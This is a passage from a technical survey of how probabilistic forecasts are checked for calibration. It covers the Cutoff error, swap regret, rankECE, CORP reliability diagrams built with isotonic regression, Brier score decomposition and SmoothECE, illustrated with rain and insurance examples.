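One of the paper's examples shows such a reversal, and also why a small distance from calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose it rains on three days in four, and a forecaster says 74% before every wet day and 76% before every dry one. Changing every score to 75% would make the forecasts calibrated, so the distance from calibration is only 0.01. But someone who takes precautions at 75% or above would take them on exactly the dry days. Their expected loss is 0.375, and swapping the two scores would cut it to zero. The Cutoff error is 0.195, which correctly indicates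 that relabelling the scores could reduce the loss by up to 0.39.

For the oscillating forecaster, missing the oscillation does little harm to most threshold decisions. The guarantee means that no monotone relabelling of the scores can reduce the expected loss by more than 0.0026 at any threshold. With τ = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.175. Someone who knew the calibration function exactly could reduce it to about 0.158, but only by making exceptions to the threshold rule in about 33 narrow ranges of score between 0.3 and 0.7. Rossellini and colleagues consider this kind of benchmark unrealistic, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

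It matters more to someone who needs the probability itself, for example to set a price. The researchers extend the guarantee to other scoring rules, including the Brier score, which is twice the average threshold loss over all values of τ. No monotone relabelling of the oscillating forecaster's scores could improve the Brier score by more than about 0.005, but replacing each score with its true frequency would improve it by 0.02.

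They also tested the guarantee in 100 simulations. In each one, they fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases whose true frequencies followed a mixture of a straight line and a parabola. Logistic regression fits the parabola badly, so miscalibration grew with the parabola's share of the mixture. With a threshold of 0.35, small values of the Cutoff error and of the true calibration error came with small possible savings, but a small distance from calibration often did not.

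Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues repeated this set-up in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), with estimates from 1,000 cases. When the true frequencies followed the parabola alone, the estimated Cutoff error averaged 0.136, but the ECE with ten equal-width bins averaged only 0.064 and varied widely. The best-fitting logistic curve is nearly flat here, so almost all the scores fall into one or two bins, where the errors cancel. But the errors keep the same sign over long runs of ranks, so they add up on a cumulative plot, and equal-count bins would also have revealed them.

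### Why the true calibration error can't be estimated in general

The true calibration error gives a stronger guarantee than the Cutoff error. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no relabelling of any kind can reduce the loss by more than the true calibration error. But for continuous scores, no method can estimate it reliably in every population.

Consider two populations in which all the scores are close to 0.5 and no two are equal. In the first, each event happens with probability equal to its score, so the forecaster is calibrated. In the second, the range of scores is split into a vast number of tiny intervals, and a coin toss has decided whether the event always or never happens in each one. Every score in the second population is therefore wrong by about 0.5. But if the intervals are so narrow that a sample never includes two scores from the same one, the outcomes look like independent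 coin tosses in both populations, and no calculation on the sample can tell the two apart.

Chatterjee and Barber give a precise version for the average squared error. If the scores can take every value in some interval around c, then for any estimator there is a population in which its average is wrong by at least about c(1 − c)/2. This limit doesn't depend on the sample size. At c = 0.5 it is 0.125, which matches the example. The average squared errors in the two populations are 0 and 0.25, so an estimator that gives the same answer for both must be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of them.

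Lee and colleagues showed that some miscalibration escapes any test unless the calibration function is reasonably smooth, and estimation relies on the same assumption. Without assumptions, an estimator can still converge to the right answer for each fixed predictor, as the neighbour-product estimate does, but nobody can guarantee how much data that will take.

The problem doesn't arise when a forecaster uses only a few values. If those values are always at least b apart, Rossellini and colleagues show that the true calibration error is at most 1 + 1/b times the distance from calibration, which can be estimated. For rain forecasts in steps of 10%, the factor is 11. They also prove that a recalibration method can guarantee a low calibration error in every population only if its output is usually one of a limited number of values. Methods that fit a smooth rising curve, including the usual logistic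 correction, therefore can't provide this guarantee.

### The price of a stronger guarantee

A guarantee limited to monotone relabellings can still cover systematic overconfidence. The too-extreme forecaster with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s is overconfident, but the correction for it rises with the score, so the guarantee covers it, and its Cutoff error is 0.0625. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that this limit captures only a general upward or downward bias in the probabilities and ignores systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. Their objection does apply to errors whose correction would rise and fall repeatedly.

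*Swap regret* is how much a decision maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another one. The Cutoff error limits it for decisions with few options. Roth and Shi showed in 2024 that the regret is at most proportional to the number of possible actions times the Cutoff error. This is because each action is the best choice over one range of probabilities, and the total error in each range can't exceed the Cutoff error. The guarantee is weaker when there are many options, such as when setting a price.

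Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, for decisions with any number of options, no measure can both limit the swap regret of people who act on the exact forecasts and approach zero in large samples from a calibrated forecaster. Suppose calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and each decision maker picks a number and has a loss equal to its squared distance from the outcome. In a sample, every forecast is different, so with hindsight each could be swapped for its own outcome, which would reduce the loss to zero. The regret is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample.

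Their solution is for decision makers to round the forecasts before acting on them, so that each rounded value occurs many times. They propose a measure called Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), which is calculated as follows:

1. Round each score at random to the multiple of 1/m just above or below it, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged.
2. Find how often the event happens at each rounded score.
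3. For each threshold on the grid, add up how far these frequencies lie on the wrong side of it, weighted by the share of cases and with an allowance of up to 1/m for rounding. Take the largest total.
4. Repeat with m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and pick the m for which the larger of this total and 1/m is smallest. That larger number is the SCDL.

Someone who rounds forecasts in the same way, with the chosen m, has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with this guarantee can have an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Twice the binned ECE, with about n^(1/3) bins, also bounds the swap regret of people who round, but its sampling error shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3). With a million forecasts, ignoring constants, this rate gives an error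 of 0.01, compared with 0.001 for 1/√n.

Decision makers who round the forecasts lose their finer detail. Rounding also brings back bins, although their width now depends on the data, and it doesn't expose fast oscillation. If someone rounded the oscillating forecaster's scores to the nearest 0.05, each rounded value would cover about four cycles, and the errors would nearly cancel. Decisions based on the rounded scores would be safe because they could no longer depend on the differences that were wrong.

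In the researchers' own experiment, the Cutoff error correlated closely with swap regret for ordinary logistic forecasts. When they replaced every score f with 1 − f, the Cutoff error was still an upper limit on the regret but no longer correlated with it. SCDL correlated moderately with the regret, and the ECE correlated highly.

### Comparing neighbouring forecasts

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE is the average of their neighbour-product estimate over samples of n forecasts. It never exceeds the true average squared miscalibration, and it falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total of all the rises and falls in the miscalibration from the lowest score to the highest. For the oscillating forecaster, V is 40, so with 5,000 forecasts rankECE is at most about 0.008 below the true value of 0.02.

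They also turn the estimate into a test. If the forecasts are calibrated, the estimate has a mean of zero and is approximately normal in large samples, with a standard error of

√(average of s²(1 − s)² / n)

The standard error is about 0.003 for the 5,000 scores, so the oscillating forecaster's estimate of 0.02 is more than six standard errors above zero. In the ten-forecast example, the estimate of −0.092 is 1.6 standard errors below zero. This is no sign of miscalibration, because only large positive values indicate it.

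In simulations, the test was about as powerful as a kernel-based test that compares every pair of forecasts, and with 500 forecasts it ran more than 2,000 times faster. The test fails when the errors change sign many times between neighboring scores. If there were only 2,000 forecasts and the true frequency alternated 20,000 times between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score, rankECE would be at most 0.0002, compared with a true value of 0.04.

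The neighbour test also has the opposite weakness to the Kuiper test. It depends on the square of the error, so small errors have almost no effect on it, even when many forecasts share them. The table gives approximate chances of rejecting calibration at the 5% level with the same 5,000 scores.

| Test | Oscillating error, average size 0.127 | Steady error of 0.05 in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
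| Kuiper | 5% | Over 95% |
| Chi-squared, 10 bins | 3% | Over 95% |
| Chi-squared, 100 bins aligned with the cycles | Nearly 100% | 65% |
| Chi-squared, 100 bins shifted by half a width | 3% | 65% |
| Neighbour products | Nearly 100% | 11% |

The neighbour test would need about 85,000 forecasts to detect the steady error half the time. An analyst who suspects both kinds of fault can run it alongside the Kuiper test, each with a 2.5% false alarm rate.

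Chatterjee and Barber also prove a decision guarantee that covers relabellings with up to M separate rising or falling pieces. The possible saving is at most

√(rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n)

This covers more kinds of relabelling than the Cutoff guarantee, but the limit is much looser. With 5,000 forecasts and a single piece, the limit is about 0.057 even if rankECE is zero. For the forecaster with the steady error, the limit is about 0.067, while the Cutoff guarantee limits the saving to 0.05, or to 0.025 if the relabelling keeps the scores in order.

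## Reliability curves without hand-chosen bins

A reliability diagram doesn't need hand-chosen bins. The CORP diagram, introduced by Dimitriadis and colleagues, keeps the same two axes but uses the data to determine which forecasts to group. CORP stands for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and pool-adjacent-violators, the algorithm that computes the curve.

CORP assumes that the calibration function never falls as the forecast probability rises, so events given 70% happen at least as often as events given 60%. It uses isotonic regression to find the curve that meets this condition with the smallest total squared distance from the outcomes. The same curve is also best under every other proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters expect to do best by stating the true probability.

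### Pooling adjacent violators

The algorithm takes three steps:

1. Sort the forecasts by score and treat each outcome as a block of its own, with tied scores sharing a block.
2. Go up the list. Whenever a block has a lower average outcome than the block before it, merge the two.
3. After each merger, compare the new block with the one before it, and merge again if the average still falls.

The outcomes of the ten forecasts, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The first fall is from the second forecast to the third, so these two merge into a block averaging 0.5. The next fall is from the fifth to the sixth, and these also merge into a block averaging 0.5. That average is below the fourth forecast's outcome of 1, so the fourth joins the block and raises its average to 2/3.

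The seventh and eighth forecasts then merge into a block with an average outcome of 0.5. This is lower than the previous block's 2/3, so the two blocks merge. The new block covers the fourth to eighth forecasts and has three events in five, an average of 0.6. The last two outcomes are both 1, so no more merging is needed.

| Scores in the block | Events | Average score | Fitted level |
|---|---|---|---|
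| 0.05 | 0 of 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15, 0.25 | 1 of 2 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 to 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 0.85, 0.95 | 2 of 2 | 0.90 | 1 |

The CORP diagram plots the fitted level against the score and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Each horizontal stretch is a bin, and its height is the frequency of the event in that bin. Analysts don't choose the number of bins or their boundaries, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same curve. The calculation is also fast. *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (Raikova, 2026) reports that a standard program fits ten million values in 0.17 seconds on one processor core.

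### The largest convex curve under the running total

An equivalent description of isotonic regression starts with a plot of the running total of outcomes against the number of forecasts included so far. For the ten forecasts, the totals after 0 through 10 forecasts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6.

Now stretch a string underneath these points, from the first to the last, and pull it tight. It forms the largest convex curve that never goes above the running total, where convex means that the slope never decreases. The string bends at (1, 0), (3, 1) and (8, 4) on its way from (0, 0) to (10, 6). Its four slopes are

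0/1 = 0, 1/2 = 0.5, 3/5 = 0.6 and 2/2 = 1

which are the fitted levels. *Distribution-free properties of isotonic regression* (2018) states this as a lemma for any sequence of numbers. The slope between two corners is the average outcome of the forecasts between them, and convexity is the same requirement as averages that never fall. Raikova describes each merger in the algorithm as removing a corner where the curve bends the wrong way.

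CORP and the cumulative plot of differences therefore start from almost the same sums. At each rank k, the running total of outcomes equals the running total of scores plus n times C_k, the height of the cumulative plot. The CORP blocks begin and end at ranks 0, 1, 3, 8 and 10, where the heights are 0, −0.005, 0.055, 0.08 and 0.10. The secant slopes between these points are −0.05, +0.30, +0.05 and +0.10, and adding each block's average score gives the CORP values 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 again.

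The string has to go under the plot of outcomes, though, not the plot of differences, because CORP assumes that the event frequency r(s) never falls as the forecast s increases. The miscalibration r(s) − s can fall even when the frequency rises. For example, if r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s, the miscalibration is 0.25 − 0.5s, which falls as s increases.

### How much the bins can change a diagram

Dimitriadis and colleagues use rain forecasts for Niamey to show how the number of bins can change a reliability diagram. For the statistically corrected weather model, equal-width diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins look drastically different. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, an earlier version of the same work, point to a sharp upward spike near a score of 0.25 in the ten-bin diagram, which the CORP curve does not have.

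*Calibrate* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for examining a model's probabilities, gives a similar example in which going from eight bins to ten greatly changed the diagram for a classifier of breast tumours. The paper instead learns the curve with a flexible regression model. That model also has a maximum number of bins, but changing the maximum had little effect on the curve.

The Niamey data cover only 92 days, so ten bins hold about nine forecasts each. Near a score of 0.5, the average of nine outcomes has a standard error of about 0.17. With consistency bars, readers would have seen that they couldn't trust the shape of any of the three diagrams. CORP stops the analyst from picking the most convenient picture and averages over more cases where the outcomes are erratic, but it can't add information to the 92 outcomes.

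Simulations suggest that this automatic grouping is also accurate. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulated calibrated forecasters with several distributions of scores, and compared CORP with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins and with equal-count bins whose number grew with the sample. CORP had the smallest mean squared error at every sample size. In further simulations, it did slightly worse than using very few bins when the true curve was nearly horizontal.

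For continuous scores, CORP's typical error shrinks as 1/n^(1/3), the same rate as for bins whose number grows as the cube root of n. So its advantages are a smaller constant factor and not having to know the best number of bins. For the forecaster with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s and 1,000 forecasts, the large-sample formula gives a typical error of about 0.040 away from the ends of the curve. The best fixed number of bins, six, gives 0.044.

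### Bands around the curve

Dimitriadis and colleagues add either a consistency band or a confidence band to the diagram. To draw a consistency band around the diagonal, they simulate calibrated outcomes as for consistency bars, refit the curve to each simulated set, and shade the middle 90% of the fitted values at each score. A confidence band lies around the fitted curve, and they simulate its outcomes using the fitted levels as probabilities. In large samples, a formula can replace the simulation for consistency bands. Over 1,000 simulated data sets per setting, both bands covered the right values about as often as intended, or slightly more often.

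The consistency band is better justified than the confidence band. Under the null hypothesis the scores are the true probabilities, so the simulation reproduces exactly the variation that a calibrated forecaster would show. The consistency band also doesn't depend on assuming that the curve rises, because the diagonal rises. The confidence band relies on resampling from a fitted step function, and Henzi and colleagues note that the bootstrap is inconsistent for isotonic regression, so such a band may not become correct even with more data.

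Both bands also apply to one score at a time. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) construct a band that contains the whole calibration function with 95% confidence at any sample size in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, assuming only that outcomes are independent and the function never decreases. Suppose 80 events occur among 100 forecasts with scores from 0.70 to 0.75. None of these cases can have a higher true frequency than cases at 0.75, so the group's lower confidence limit, about 0.71, is also a lower limit at every score of 0.75 or more. Similarly, the group's upper limit, about 0.87, applies at every score of 0.70 or less. The method calculates these limits for every run of neighbouring forecasts, widens them to allow for the number of runs, and keeps the tightest limits at each score.

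This guarantee makes the band wide, and its authors recommend at least 5,000 forecasts. They apply it to a model that predicts low birth weight. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test clearly rejects calibration for this model, but the band contains the whole diagonal. These results are compatible because the test is more sensitive and may have found a real fault, while the band limits how large that fault can be. The limits are especially tight for predicted risks below 10%, the range that matters most in this application.

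### Splitting the Brier score

The recalibrated probabilities also give a measure of miscalibration. Let B_X be the Brier score of the original forecasts, B_C the Brier score after replacing each forecast with its fitted level, and B_R the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the overall event frequency. Dimitriadis and colleagues define

- miscalibration: MCB = B_X − B_C
- discrimination: DSC = B_R − B_C
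- uncertainty: UNC = B_R

so that B_X = MCB − DSC + UNC.

MCB is how much recalibrating the forecasts improves the score, and DSC is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast. UNC depends only on the outcomes. Meteorologists have split the Brier score like this since Murphy's work in 1973, but the classical version isn't exact when different forecast values share a bin. The CORP version is always exact, its MCB and DSC are never negative, and the same formulas work for any proper scoring rule.

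For the ten forecasts, B_X is 0.2525. After recalibration, the two forecasts at 0.5 contribute 0.5 to the total squared error and the five at 0.6 contribute 1.2, so B_C is 1.7/10 = 0.17. The event occurred in six of the ten cases, so B_R is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. MCB is therefore 0.0825 and DSC is 0.07.

Without the assumption that the curve rises, the event frequency at each of the ten distinct scores would be that score's own outcome, and the recalibrated forecasts would be perfect. The miscalibration term would then be 0.2525 and the discrimination term 0.24. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* proves that the isotonic terms are never larger than these unpooled ones.

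For the Niamey forecasts, the split is as follows.

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weather ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Extended climatology, a reference forecast | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Data-driven method | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The raw ensemble's Brier score was worse than a constant forecast's, but only because the ensemble was miscalibrated. It separated wet days from dry ones better than its statistically corrected version did, and recalibrating it would have lowered its Brier score to 0.200.

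However, MCB is positive even for a calibrated forecaster, because the fitted curve follows chance variation in the outcomes. If the ten forecasts were calibrated, the most likely set of outcomes would be five non-events followed by five events. That set also gives an MCB of exactly 0.0825, so the observed value is not evidence of miscalibration. With 92 calibrated forecasts, chance alone would produce an MCB of roughly 0.01 or more, which could account for much of the 0.017 and 0.018 in the table.

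Overfitting makes B_C too low, which inflates MCB and DSC by the same amount because both terms subtract B_C. Analysts who compare two forecasters need some measure of this noise. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) develops large-sample tests for the separate terms.

### What the rising curve flattens

If the true frequency falls over some range of scores, the fitted curve can't fall with it and has a flat stretch instead. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, gives an example from insurance, where the forecast is a premium and the outcome is the cost of claims. In simulated data, the average cost is about 42 above the premium for premiums below 1,000, and 25 below it for higher ones. The true curve drops from about 1,042 to 975 at a premium of 1,000. With enough data, the isotonic curve is flat around the drop, for premiums from roughly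 960 to 1,030. It still shows that low premiums are too low and high ones too high, but not that the average cost falls.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) treats horizontal segments as a sign of poor reliability. Noise also produces them, as it did for the five scores with ten forecasts each that share the level 0.6, so a flat stretch is a reason to look closer. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues offer a formal check that uses their band before they adjust it to contain the fitted curve. If the lower limit of this unadjusted band exceeds the upper limit at any score, the true curve must decrease somewhere.

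CORP removes almost all of a rapid oscillation. Even with unlimited data, it would merge each of the oscillating forecaster's 50 cycles into one block and draw a fine staircase within about 0.006 of the diagonal. MCB would be close to zero, although the average squared error is 0.02. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* explains that the split counts this error as missing discrimination.

Dimitriadis and colleagues defend the assumption that the reliability curve never falls as natural, because practitioners routinely dismiss a falling curve as an artefact. Their argument is reasonable for forecasts from a sensible model with a few hundred cases, but less convincing when the data are plentiful and the analyst has reason to suspect that the forecaster ranks cases wrongly.

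### Noisy ends

The fitted curve is least reliable at its two ends. When the outcomes are ordered from lowest score to highest, the curve's first level is the average of the first k outcomes, with k chosen to make that average as small as possible. So if the first outcome is 0, the curve starts at 0, whatever the later outcomes are.

For the forecaster with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s, the event happens about 25% of the time at the lowest scores. The lowest forecast is therefore followed by a non-event about 75% of the time, and the curve then starts at 0 instead of 0.25. At the top of the scale, the curve ends at 1 instead of 0.75 equally often. More data doesn't make these errors less likely, though it narrows the range of scores affected. *Isotonic Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) proves that isotonic regression can be inconsistent at the boundary for this reason.

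The problem is milder for a calibrated forecaster who uses scores close to 0 and 1, since the true frequencies there are also close to 0 and 1. For practical work, Wüthrich advises merging the lowest bins together and the highest bins together, which brings back a small manual choice, but only at the edges.

### Kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing needs no assumption that the curve rises. To estimate the frequency at a score t, it averages all the outcomes, giving the most weight to forecasts closest to t:

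estimate at t = Σ K(t, S_i) R_i / Σ K(t, S_i)

The kernel K(t, S_i) is often a bell curve, proportional to exp(−(t − S_i)²/(2σ²)). Its width σ, the *bandwidth*, replaces the number of bins. A small bandwidth gives a detailed but noisy curve, and a large one gives a smooth curve that can blur real changes.

In the ten-forecast example, with t = 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.1, the forecasts at 0.45 and 0.55 each get a weight of 0.88, those at 0.35 and 0.65 get 0.32, those at 0.25 and 0.75 get 0.04, and the rest get almost nothing. The estimate, which is the weighted average of the outcomes, is 0.61. With a bandwidth of 0.05, nearly all the weight goes to the two closest forecasts. The event occurred for one of them, and the estimate is 0.51.

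The bandwidth may not matter much when there are enough data. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) draws a smoothed diagram with a bandwidth of 0.1 and finds that it mostly agrees with the binned version. Wüthrich is more cautious about a related method that fits a small regression around each point. In the insurance example, its curves showed roughly the right miscalibration but were wiggly. In a more complicated case, it would be hard to tell whether the wiggles came from noise or from real miscalibration.

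### SmoothECE and its bandwidth rule

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, choose the bandwidth by a rule. They first smooth the errors R − S instead of the outcomes, and add up the size of what remains:

smECE(σ) = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, S_i)(R_i − S_i)| dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

Here each kernel has a total weight of 1, and any weight that would fall below 0 or above 1 is reflected back into the range, which reduces the bias at the ends. As σ grows, errors of opposite sign cancel over wider ranges, so smECE(σ) can only fall or stay the same. Exactly one bandwidth therefore satisfies smECE(σ) = σ, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. This value, called SmoothECE, is both the calibration error and the bandwidth for the diagram. Lane warns that another measure has the same name but uses a fixed bandwidth of 0.01.

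The rule comes from a bound on the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the scores that would make them calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that this distance is at most smECE(σ) + σ for any bandwidth. The first term falls with σ and the second rises, so setting them equal roughly balances the two. At the chosen bandwidth,

(distance from calibration)/2 ≤ SmoothECE ≤ 2 √(distance from calibration)

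For the forecaster with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s and unlimited data, SmoothECE is about 0.118, close to the true calibration error of 0.125. For the oscillating forecaster, SmoothECE is only about 0.005, compared with a true calibration error of 0.127, because the chosen bandwidth is wide enough that the positive and negative errors within each cycle mostly cancel.

SmoothECE closely tracks the distance from calibration, so it shares that measure's weakness as a guide to decisions. For the forecaster who says 74% before every wet day and 76% before every dry one, SmoothECE is only about 0.055. The Cutoff error is 0.195, which shows the problem more clearly.

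SmoothECE has no bins to adjust, but noise still affects it. By a rough calculation, a calibrated forecaster with 1,000 evenly spread forecasts would have a SmoothECE of about 0.03, the same as the ECE with ten bins. This value is inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so it would fall to about 0.003 with a million forecasts.

Because the rule sets the bandwidth equal to the calibration error, it smooths the curve more heavily for worse-calibrated forecasters, and more data do not reduce the smoothing. With a million forecasts from the forecaster whose SmoothECE is 0.118, the bandwidth would still be about 0.118. A sudden change in calibration over a range of 0.05 would remain blurred, whereas CORP would locate it precisely if the curve rose throughout. Błasiok and Nakkiran acknowledge that they are not trying to minimize the error of the curve alone, because they want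 a curve and a calibration measure that go together.

The curve shows smoothed outcomes rather than smoothed errors, since adding a smoothed error to the score could give a "frequency" below 0 or above 1. The line's thickness shows how many forecasts lie near each score, and a shaded bootstrap band shows the uncertainty. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that the plot gives little help in choosing between recalibration by binning and by isotonic regression, because it doesn't show sharpness.

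Błasiok and Nakkiran demonstrate the diagram on image classification, solar flares, rain in Finland and a synthetic data set whose true curve rises and falls. The comparisons are visual and don't measure which diagram is more accurate. The Finnish forecasters forecast only in multiples of 10%, and Błasiok and Nakkiran accept that one bin per value is a very reasonable choice there.

### Reading off a recalibrated probability

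CORP and kernel curves both show directly how often an event happens when the forecaster gives it, say, an 80% chance. The reader finds 0.8 on the horizontal axis and reads the frequency from the vertical axis. For the raw ensemble at Niamey, CORP gives 0.481 for every score from 21/52 to 42/52, or about 0.40 to 0.81, so rain followed an 80% forecast only about half the time.

A cumulative plot contains the same information, but the reader has to choose a stretch around the score, measure its slope, and add the slope to the average score there. For a score of 0.55 in the ten-forecast example, the slope from rank 3 to rank 8 is 0.05 and the average score is 0.55. Their sum is 0.6, which CORP shows directly.

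Some users need this number for every forecast. Raikova describes online advertisers who train click-prediction models on data that omit many non-clicks, which makes the predicted probabilities too high. Before setting prices, they fit an isotonic curve to a day of held-out traffic and replace each score with the click rate on the curve. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the calibration error after this kind of correction becomes small as the fitting data grow.

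But the correction can discard useful distinctions. In the ten-forecast example, scores of 0.35 and 0.75 both become 0.6. Wüthrich recommends isotonic regression for inspecting calibration but finds its steps often too crude for setting insurance premiums, where the outcomes are very noisy and the fit may leave only a few distinct prices.
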